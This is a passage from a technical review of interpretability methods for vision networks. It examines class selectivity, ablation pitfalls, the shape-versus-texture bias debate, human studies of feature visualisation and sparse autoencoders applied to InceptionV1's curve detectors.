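Discouraging selectivity made a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, over 2% more accurate. Dividing the mean selectivity of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 by about 2.5 did not affect its accuracy, and dividing it by about 20 reduced accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made all the networks less accurate. Discouraging selectivity in single channels also reduced it in combinations of channels, so it had not simply moved there.

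These experiments show that a network can classify well without channels devoted to particular classes. This is consistent with the results of Bau and colleagues, whose network had learned to rely on a few channels for each class, even if another network could have classified well without doing so. The experiments do not settle whether networks need oriented channels, because an edge detector that fires equally often in every class has a selectivity of 0, and the penalty therefore does not push the network to remove it.

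Leavitt and Morcos make this distinction. They describe a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that removing units with strong orientation selectivity damaged classification more than removing units with weak selectivity. They regard this as evidence that some kinds of selectivity matter. Ukita's study is more relevant to oriented channels than the experiments on classes are, but it concerns orientation tuning in general, so it does not show that a particular shape part contributes to a particular prediction.

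### Redundant channels and unnatural values

The size of the loss after a channel is removed can overstate or understate how much the channel helps. For example, an experimenter may want to know whether channel A helps the network recognise right-facing dogs. The network predicts "dog" if the dog score is above 3, the highest score of any other class.

| Network | A | B | Dog score | Dog score with A set to 0 | Prediction after removal |
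|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: score = A + B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | dog |
| 2: score = A + B − 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | −6 | rival |

In network 1, A and B both detect right-facing heads. Removing A leaves the prediction unchanged, even though A contributed half of the score. Removing both channels would lower the score to 0 and change the prediction. In network 2, only B detects right-facing heads. A outputs 10 for every photograph, and the −10 in the formula cancels it. Setting A to zero makes the prediction wrong, even though A carries no information about dogs. Fixing A at 10 instead would leave the prediction unchanged.

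The first kind of redundancy is common enough to affect the experiments. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) attributes a network's robustness to damage partly to features that several units represent. In the dog-head circuit, the connections that bypass the left and right paths could provide the same kind of backup. Removing units in groups helps reveal this redundancy. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

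The best value to substitute for a removed channel's output depends on the channel. Morcos and colleagues compared setting channels to zero with setting them to their mean activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and using the mean did significantly more damage. This may be because many channels are usually inactive. The curve detector 3b:379, for example, fires in only 11% of cases, so its normal output at most positions is zero. Setting it to its mean would send a weak curve signal to the next layer from every position in the image.

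Even for such a channel, an activation of zero can be unnatural in some places, such as the rim of a clock, where curve detectors normally fire. An experimenter could instead insert the channel's activations from another photograph, or from the mirror image to test the effect of direction. If several replacements gave similar results, it would be less likely that the particular replacement value caused the damage.

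Even a large loss with a natural replacement would not prove that the label is right. Leavitt and Morcos point out that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the class whose accuracy fell most was not always the one the unit was selective for. A unit called a head detector could matter because it also responds to fur, or because it inhibits a unit for another class.

### Cue conflicts between shape and texture

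If classifiers recognise objects mainly by their texture, channels for shape parts may respond just as researchers describe but contribute little to predictions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made this concern prominent in 2019 by using style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly identified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly identified them by texture.

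*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports how often three networks classified images by shape rather than texture. When trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 did so in 17.2% of its decisions, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and AlexNet in 42.9%. After training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset with artificially changed textures, all three did so in over 75%. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training images and is not inherent to convolution.

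A network that favors texture when shape and texture conflict can still use shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose that an object's shape adds 3 to its class score and its texture adds 4. The network will always classify an image with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant as an elephant, by 4 to 3. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape provides 3 of the 7 points, so losing it could change the prediction. The conflict test would score this network as entirely texture-biased, although it depends on shape almost as much as on texture.

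*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the test for this reason and also objects to its images. The supposed texture often includes pieces of contour and colour from the second object. It covers the background as well as the object, so it occupies more of the image than the shape does. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

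### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly affected overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also affected local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which is designed to smooth fine detail but keep edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified images from 16 everyday categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on unchanged images.

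| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP ViT (a transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 with basic training much more than any other change did. The same architecture with modern training was far more robust, so architecture alone does not determine the dependence on local shape. But EfficientNet remained very sensitive, so better training does not always remove this dependence.

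The images were 224 pixels wide, so each piece was about 75 pixels wide in the 3 by 3 grid and 37 in the 6 by 6 grid. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond most strongly to arcs with a radius of 60 pixels. Such an arc can bow by about 13 pixels across the larger piece but only about 3 across the smaller one, so the finer grid cuts these arcs into almost straight fragments, while the coarser grid leaves many of them recognisable. The large drop between the two grids is therefore what one would expect if the network relied on contours of roughly this size, although it could also come from the disruption of eyes, wheels or other small parts.

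The comparison with texture is less convincing because the methods did not suppress the two cues equally. Burgert and colleagues tested the methods on 800 ImageNet images, scoring texture by fine detail and shape by edge structure. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score, while shuffling in the 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape score. A network could therefore lose more accuracy in the shape test because more of the shape had been removed. Gaussian blur removed more texture, leaving 35%, but it also lowered the shape score to 66%. The researchers acknowledge that neither cue can be removed completely and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

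Burgert and colleagues' results are good evidence that networks use local spatial structure and that the conflict test alone cannot establish a general texture bias. They are weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture. The results also do not isolate the effect of orientation. The second method they used rotates each piece of the image in place, which changes the directions of contours but also breaks them at the borders between pieces, so either effect could cause a loss of accuracy.

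How much a cue matters also depends on which classes the network has to distinguish. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on four animals at a time. One set contained pigs, cats, dogs and lions, which all have hair. The other contained pigs, hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, of which the researchers considered only the pigs hairy. Weakening the pigs' texture hurt performance more in the second set, where texture distinguished them from the other animals. The validation sets had only 50 images each, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

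Burgert and colleagues found a similar dependence on a larger scale. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. For the dog-head circuit, this suggests testing for more than one kind of mistake. A network without the right-facing unit might still use fur to tell a dog from a car, but confuse two breeds whose heads differ mainly in shape.

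### Removing units for shape

Suppressing a cue in the image affects every channel that responds to that cue, so it cannot show which channels the network used. Islam and colleagues addressed this question more directly by estimating how many units encode shape and how many encode texture, then removing the units that seemed most specific to each.

The researchers repainted photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset in five textures. A shape pair was the same photograph in two different textures, and a texture pair was two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its responses to the two images across many pairs. A high correlation on shape pairs means that the unit responds similarly when only the texture changes. The researchers added up the correlations and used the totals to estimate what shares of the layer's units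 encode shape, texture and everything else.

| Network | Units for shape, of 2,048 | Units for texture, of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet9 trained on ImageNet | 276 | 841 |

The differences are in the expected directions, but the totals are hard to interpret as counts of shape detectors. BagNet9 is a modified ResNet in which each unit takes input from only 9 by 9 pixels, far too small an area to contain most objects' outlines. Its total is still 276 shape units, only 73 fewer than the ordinary ResNet50's. Two versions of one photograph also share the object's position and size, so a unit could respond consistently to a shape pair without encoding the object's outline.

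To test the units' importance, Islam and colleagues trained a small network on the ResNet's activations to mark the object in each image. One version marked only the silhouette, and another also named the object at each pixel. They then removed the 300 most specific units of each kind and measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions.

| Units removed from the ImageNet-trained ResNet50 | Silhouette overlap | Overlap with object names |
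|---|---|---|
| none | 70.6% | 50.9% |
| 300 for shape | 61.6% | 38.0% |
| 300 for texture | 66.3% | 37.6% |
| 300 for other properties | 62.9% | 40.0% |

Removing the shape units hurt predictions on silhouettes the most, as expected from their label. But removing units for other properties hurt them almost as much, so most of the loss may come from removing any 300 units. With object names, the shape and texture units mattered about equally.

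Overlap fell further in the network trained on Stylized ImageNet. With object names, it fell from 53.7% to 25.8% without the shape units and to 27.9% without the texture units. Islam and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on shape, although the difference between the two groups is again small compared with the total drop.

The study measured how well the additional network could outline objects, not whether the ResNet still classified the photographs correctly. The ResNet's final layer may use the same units differently. The study also defined shape as an object's whole silhouette, so units for right-facing and left-facing heads could both count as shape units. Removing them together would hide any difference between the two directions.

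## Feature visualisation put to the test

Researchers first noticed many of the oriented channels in InceptionV1 through feature visualisation. Proponents of the method usually argue that it isolates what causes a channel to respond better than photographs do. If so, a person who has seen a channel's optimised images should be able to predict how the channel responds to new photographs. In 2020, researchers in Tübingen began to measure how well people can do this.

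### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave people a prediction task. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet.

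With visualisations, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials. With photographs, they chose correctly in 92%, were more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If we assume participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with visualisations and 84% with photographs.

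The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened, with participants scoring 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. When they saw just one strongly activating image and no weak ones, they scored 64% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. Many articles present a channel with just one optimised picture, so these scores may be the closest to how well their readers understand it. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable.

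The photographs had an advantage in this task because the new images came from the same collection. If a channel's top photographs all show clocks, a participant can pick the clock without knowing whether the channel responds to the rim or the numerals. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs for prediction, but it is not evidence that they are better for identifying causes.

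### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide. After trying every position for the square, they kept the copy that left the channel most active and the copy that left it least active. Participants had to choose which of the two activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

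Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference image:

- nine feature visualisations
- the nine photographs that activated the channel most
- five photographs and four visualisations
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no reference images

The experiment had over 12,000 trials, with 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first authors. After excluding crowdworkers who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 7,350 trials. Participants were right in 67 to 68% of trials with visualisations, 66 to 67% with any of the three alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Each person answered 18 main questions, so people who saw visualisations got about one more right than those who saw no reference images. The experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, so crowdworkers' carelessness is unlikely to explain the small gain.

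Even the 60% doesn't require any knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object most visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region. The score with visualisations was about 4 points higher than either of these simple rules achieves.

The results do not support the claim that visualisations reveal causes better than photographs do, but they also show no disadvantage for visualisations. Photographs led by 9 to 19 points in the earlier task, and some of that lead may have come from participants matching whole scenes. Matching scenes could not help them here because both options were copies of the same picture.

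The experiment is only indirect evidence about oriented channels. In each of nine layers, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled one channel from the branch with 3 by 3 filters and one from the pooling branch. The ten curve detectors of block 3b are all in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, so none was included. Accuracy also varied greatly between channels, from below chance to almost perfect, and the average may not apply to channels with a simple stimulus.

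The task also tests whether participants can locate the cause, not whether they can identify its direction. A 90-pixel square can hide a quarter of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, the size that activates curve detectors most. A participant who knew only that the channel responds to "something curved" would do as well as one who knew which way the curve should face. A better task for an oriented channel would have participants choose which of two rotated copies of a photograph activates the channel more. A visualisation that makes the preferred direction obvious should help them considerably.

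### Larger networks and MACO

InceptionV1 is a favourable case because researchers had adjusted feature visualisation to it for years. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses for 767 units. The networks had between 7 and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

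With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Photographs helped more than visualisations for every network where the researchers tested both. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Visualisations helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped more than visualisations.

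For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. They kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell almost to chance with visualisations and also fell sharply with photographs. Knowing what activates a unit most therefore helped little with images that activate it somewhat less.

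We can roughly estimate how much of a unit's behaviour this affects for the curve detector 3b:379. Its firing rate is 11% and its activations have an exponential tail, so the 99th percentile is at τ · ln 11, or 2.4τ, where τ is again the mean activation when the unit fires. Activations above that level contribute (1 + 2.4)/11, or 31%, of the unit's total activation, so a test on only its strongest images would leave out the other 69%. The studies used different networks, so we can't conclude that people would fail on 3b:379.

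Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tried to improve the images themselves. They found that the older method, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with far more fine detail than photographs have. Their method, MACO, prevents this by using the fact that any image is a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has an orientation, a stripe width, a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). MACO fixes the strengths at their average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only the positions:

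x* = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ*})

Here r is the fixed list of strengths, φ* is the list of phases that gives the highest activation, and F⁻¹ adds the patterns together to make an image.

The researchers gave the covered-square task to 174 people, using class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People did significantly better with MACO's images than with the older method's images, which did not help significantly more than no images. The experiment had no condition with photographs, so it does not show that MACO's images are more useful than dataset examples.

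MACO may also be poorly suited to channels for edges and lines. The fixed strengths determine how much striping the whole image contains at each orientation, so an image for a channel that responds most to vertical edges must contain as much horizontal striping as an average photograph. The optimiser can move the horizontal stripes to where they interfere least, but it can't remove them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation may sometimes need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

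### The path through earlier layers

An optimised image and a photograph can activate the same unit in different ways. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this in an unmodified InceptionV1, using a check modelled on the sanity checks for attribution maps. They visualised the units of the last layer because each stands for a known class. They ran each visualisation through the network and compared the resulting activations with those produced by photographs.

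The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the same units rank near the top for both images. For each layer, the researchers scaled the result between two reference values:

score = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_vis is the correlation between a class's visualisation and photographs of that class, ρ_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30 would give a score of 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualisation activates the layer as a real photograph of the class does, and a score of 0 means it resembles such photographs no more than a photograph of another class does.

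The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation of a cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but the score was also low in some middle layers, where researchers have described units for parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images.

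This is strong evidence for class units. The scaled score is probably least informative in the earliest layers. Almost every photograph contains edges, so photographs of the same class may be only slightly more alike in those layers than photographs of different classes. But this would not explain the low scores in later layers.

The check did not cover curve or edge channels, so it does not confirm or refute their visualisations. A curve detector in 3b has fewer layers below it for an optimiser to exploit than a class unit does. Drawn curves, rotated photographs and the weights also provide independent evidence that curves make the 3b units fire. However, the visualisations of these units contain bright hues and comb-like lines, which may activate early channels that an ordinary curve does not.

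An experimenter could easily adapt the check to 3b:379 by replacing photographs of the same class with photographs that strongly activate the unit, and photographs of other classes with ones that don't activate it. Comparing activations in the layers from conv2d0 to 3a, around the place where the unit fires, would show whether the optimised curve excites the unit by the same route as curves in photographs. Edge filters in conv2d0 don't need this check, because their weights apply directly to pixels.

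*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the comparison with a different kind of visualisation. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and maximises

activation of the unit − λ · (distance from the photograph's activations in an earlier layer)

With a suitable λ, the changed photographs followed the natural path closely. On average, they were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. With λ set to zero, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations. Some of the improvement follows from the method itself, which starts from a photograph and penalises departures from that photograph's activations. The results still show that an image can raise a unit's activation without leaving the natural path.

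Starting the optimisation from a photograph of a clock could show which part of the rim it strengthens for an oriented channel. But the method can also add things that were not in the starting image. When the researchers maximised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, features of a bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore use an attribution map to hide changes in places that did not contribute to the original activation.

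### Two units with the same maximum and minimum

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method based on maximally activating images, however realistic those images are. Suppose that a user knows the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. The user wants to predict the activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other rule can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any prediction rule D, there is another unit f′ with the same two images and the same two activations for which

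max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

where D(x) is the rule's prediction for image x. This holds for functions in general and for neural networks, including trained ones. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure of telling whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two invented units illustrate the problem. If θ is the angle between a drawn bar and the preferred bar, a broad unit outputs 10 · cos² θ and a narrow unit outputs 10 · cos²⁰ θ.

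| Angle from the preferred bar | Broad unit | Narrow unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 10 |
| 15° | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 30° | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 45° | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 60° | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

Among these bars, both units respond most to the preferred one and least to the one at right angles to it, so a perfect visualisation of the maximum and minimum would be identical for the two units. Anyone using those images to predict the response to a bar at 30° would have to give the same answer for both. The actual responses are 7.5 and 0.6, so that answer would be off by at least 3.45 for one of the units.

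The photographs that activate the units most would not separate them either, since those photographs would contain bars at the preferred angle in both cases. Several other measurements would:

- **A tuning curve.** A single drawn bar at 30° is enough to tell the units apart. The full curve shows that the broad unit falls to half its maximum at 45° and the narrow one at 15°.
- **The orientation selectivity index.** With bars at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the index is 0.5 for the broad unit and almost 1 for the narrow one.
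- **Photographs from the middle of the range.** Photographs with an activation of about 5 could contain bars 45° off for the broad unit, but only 15° off for the narrow one. Some would instead contain faint bars at a better angle, so this evidence is less clean.
- **The frequency of strong responses.** If bars in every direction are equally common, the broad unit's activation is above 5 for 50% of them and the narrow unit's for 17%.

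The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with the finding that visualisations often help people. It shows that this help depends on extra assumptions about the unit, for example that its activation changes slowly as the image changes. Geirhos and colleagues found that a user can tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum if the rate of change has a known and sufficiently strict limit. Curve detectors may not satisfy such a limit, since tiny changes to a drawn curve can move their activations by several standard deviations.

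Tuning curves also rely on an assumption about how a unit responds between the measured angles. If an experimenter draws bars every 15 degrees, the unit could still respond unexpectedly at 22 degrees. The experimenter can test the assumption by drawing more bars, but a visualisation of the maximum provides no measurements between the extremes with which to test it.

### Exploring and confirming

The main reply to these criticisms is that careful researchers never relied on visualisations alone. Olah and colleagues recommended from the start using them together with dataset examples, which is how they changed their description of unit 4a:143 from the top of a dog's head to fur. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and recommend using visualisations to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it.

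In the covered-square experiment of 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues found that showing people a mixture of photographs and visualisations helped no more than showing either kind alone. Combining them helps when a researcher notices that they conflict, or that they suggest several possible causes of a unit's response, and draws new stimuli to decide between the possibilities. For example, optimised images suggested that the curve detectors respond to arcs, and researchers tested this with drawn shapes that could have shown otherwise. Researchers inspected many of the other unit families in InceptionV1's early layers for only a few minutes, so the names of those families are closer to hypotheses.

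Using visualisations to confirm a description is even riskier when the network comes from someone else, because its owner could alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider the method unreliable for an outside auditor. They note that other research has found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

### Newer methods, and what a unit tolerates

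Several recent methods try to make visualisations more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs or patches that activate a unit strongly. It then optimises a new image until the activations of each earlier channel are distributed much as they are for those examples, instead of maximising the unit's activation. It compares two distributions by sorting their values and pairing them in order. If a channel outputs 9, 1 and 5 for the new image and 2, 4 and 0 for a photograph, the method compares 9 with 4, 5 with 2 and 1 with 0. Patterns that repeat across the whole image produce too many high values, so the method discourages them.

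VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This should keep grass out of a beak unit's visualisation, for example, if grass appears in the unit's photographs but does not contribute to its activation. In the researchers' evaluation, which included a user study, VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including MACO.

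The method has two weaknesses for oriented channels. Sorting the values discards their positions, but a curve detector depends on where the small arcs lie. The researchers acknowledge that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL also builds its images to resemble a unit's top photographs, so they no longer provide an independent check on those photographs. If all the photographs show clocks and the relevance scores fail to exclude the numerals, the visualisation will wrongly include them too.

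Other methods use image generators. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes two, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, that adjust the prompt given to a diffusion model until its pictures activate the unit. It also proposes EnergyDPS, a method for units inside a network. The paper warns that hand-made constraints on the image may introduce biases, but a generator can also add details of its own. It may also be easier to describe a bus in a prompt than an arc at a particular angle.

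All of these methods still look for what a unit prefers. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, look for what it tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from the image x* that a unit prefers. It searches for images that are as different as possible from x* in some earlier layer, or in the pixels, but activate the unit about equally. If a(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer and u(x) is the unit's activation, the search tries to make both of these numbers as small as possible:

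−‖a(x) − a(x*)‖ and |u(x) − u(x*)|

The two goals conflict, so the method favours images that no other image beats on both. For example, it can keep both an image at distance 8 whose activation differs by 3 and one at distance 5 whose activation differs by 1. It discards an image at distance 4 whose activation differs by 2, because the one at distance 5 is better on both goals. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates, so it needs only the network's responses, not its weights.

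The researchers mainly tested class units of ResNet50. In a version of the network trained to resist small deliberate changes, the images for 77 units produced on average 34% less activation than the preferred image. They differed more from the preferred image in pixels than any of the rotated, shifted or resized copies the researchers tried, and the most extreme of those copies produced much less activation than these images did. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

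The method can also run in reverse, looking for small changes that silence a unit. For the same 77 units, it found images that removed all activation at about a quarter of the pixel distance. Together, the two searches show some changes that leave a unit active and some that silence it, which a single preferred image cannot show.

Tausani and colleagues also produced images for units in intermediate convolutional layers, so the method could be applied to curve detectors. If the usual description is right, the images should vary in colour, lighting and fill while the arc's orientation stays roughly the same. An image that kept the activation high without an arc would be evidence that the detector also responds to something else. The search could also distinguish the two invented units. If it let each unit's activation fall by 34%, the bar could turn by 36° for the broad unit but only 12° for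 the narrow one.

Measuring orientation in this way would be inefficient, though. A search that rewards pixel differences may change the brightness of the whole picture more readily than it turns a bar, so an unchanged direction in its images would not prove that the unit is sensitive to direction. The search also uses an image generator trained on naturalistic pictures, which limits what it can find. A tuning curve from drawn bars would measure the range of angles directly, and Stretch-and-Squeeze would be more useful for finding changes the experimenter had not thought to draw.

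## Missing orientations: from single curve channels to a shared curve subspace

The preferred orientations of InceptionV1's ten curve detectors have gaps between them, but the circle detectors in the next block need curves in every orientation. Either the network handles some orientations badly, or it represents them in combinations of channels that researchers miss when they examine one channel at a time.

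### More features than channels

At one position in an image, a layer's activations form a vector with one entry per channel. A feature here is something the network represents by a direction in this vector space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the channels. The simplest direction has one active channel and all the others at zero. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions.

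Suppose a layer has four channels and each feature activates two of them. The channels form six pairs, so they can represent six features. A later unit can detect the feature for channels 1 and 2 by adding their activations and subtracting 1. When only that feature is present, the activations are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the unit outputs 1. The other five units receive at most 1 − 1 = 0 and do not fire. However, if the features for channels 1 and 2 and for channels 3 and 4 occur together, all four channels output 1 and all six units fire. This arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same place. It also makes every channel polysemantic, because each one helps represent three features.

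A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from a large sample of activation vectors. For an activation vector x, it computes the strength f_i of each feature and then rebuilds x from the features' directions d_i:

f = ReLU(W x + c)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, with weight λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

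In the four-channel example, the autoencoder could reconstruct the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) with one feature for each of the two active channels, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) reconstructs it equally well at a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss therefore favours directions for frequent patterns, even when the patterns involve several channels.

### Curve features in the gaps

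Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers of InceptionV1, with twice as many features as inputs in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in 3a and 3b. To save computation, Gorton used only the branch with 3 by 3 filters in 3a and the branch with 5 by 5 filters in 3b. The 5 by 5 branch has 96 units, so its autoencoder has 768 features. Gorton took training vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, choosing positions with large activations more often because most positions show background and activate the layer only weakly.

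Gorton then repeated the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors* on the features of 3b. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations where no single unit had responded strongly. A combination of units can detect a missing orientation if, for example, two polysemantic units both fire for it but otherwise fire for different things.

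The autoencoders also separated the functions of some units that had been hard to interpret:

- **Unit 44 of conv2d1.** Olah and colleagues could not classify this unit. The autoencoder split its activity among features for brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.
- **Unit 376 of 3b.** This unit responds to object boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. It contributed to a general boundary feature and to a separate feature for fur boundaries in the same orientation.
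- **Unit 359 of 3b.** This is one of the double curve detectors. It contributed mainly to three features: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature for unit 359 was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation fell for the double feature and rose for the two single-curve features.

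This trend is weaker evidence than it appears, because the penalty favours it. Suppose that unit 359 has an activation of 3 for either curve, and that each curve also activates other units with a combined length of 4. Describing a curve with the double feature and a second feature for the remainder incurs a penalty of (3 + 4)λ = 7λ, while describing it with one feature incurs √(3² + 4²)λ = 5λ. Increasing λ therefore favours the single feature, whatever later layers do with the activations. But the split is possible only if the other units in the branch distinguish the two curves, so the trend does show that this information is available there.

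Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The photographs for each feature came from ten levels of its activation, which is a better check than looking only at the strongest examples. However, Gorton did not test whether later layers use the gap-filling features.

### Branches, and animals facing left or right

*Branch Specialization* found that all 30 curve-related units of 3b are in the 5 by 5 branch, where a random arrangement would put only about a fifth of them. Gorton later trained autoencoders on the whole of 3b and found that many features spread across several branches, contrary to an earlier assumption that most would stay within one. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weights in the 5 by 5 branch, and others had almost none there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, consistent with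 *Branch Specialization*. An autoencoder trained on one branch can still find real features, but it misses those that depend on channels in other branches.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to blocks 4a to 4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k strongest features (here k = 32) for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero, without a penalty term. Bozoukov used 16 times as many features as channels and made the encoder's weights a transposed copy of the decoder's, to reduce the number of features that never fire.

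Many features with large weights from the 5 by 5 branches of 4b and 4c responded to animals facing left or right, or to animals on one side of the picture. In one example, a left-facing feature and a right-facing feature in 4b both fed a feature for animal faces in 4c, which then fed features in 4d for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dogs' legs. This resembles the dog-head circuit. In 4d and 4e, the features of the 5 by 5 branch seemed to respond more to particular species than to directions.

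Bozoukov calls the animal-face feature specialised because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5 by 5 branch. Whether 40% is high depends on how the share was calculated. The branch has 64 of the 512 units in 4c, so if a feature had equal weights from all 512, the branch would contribute 12.5% of the sum of squared weights. The norm is the square root of that sum, so the norm of the branch's weights alone would be 35% of the whole, and 40% is barely above that. The 80% that Gorton found for a feature in 3b is well above an even spread on either measure, which would be 20% of the squared weights or 45% of the norm.

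The direction labels also come from example images. Animals facing left and animals on the left of the picture are different stimuli, and the experiments did not mirror or move any photographs to separate them. The study is therefore a good source of candidate features for oriented parts, but it gives little evidence about how accurately the labels describe them.

### How many curve features there are

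Gorton's gap-filling features suggest that InceptionV1 has more than ten curve features, but the number may depend on the autoencoder. Because orientation varies continuously, an autoencoder with room for more features can divide the same range of orientations into narrower pieces.

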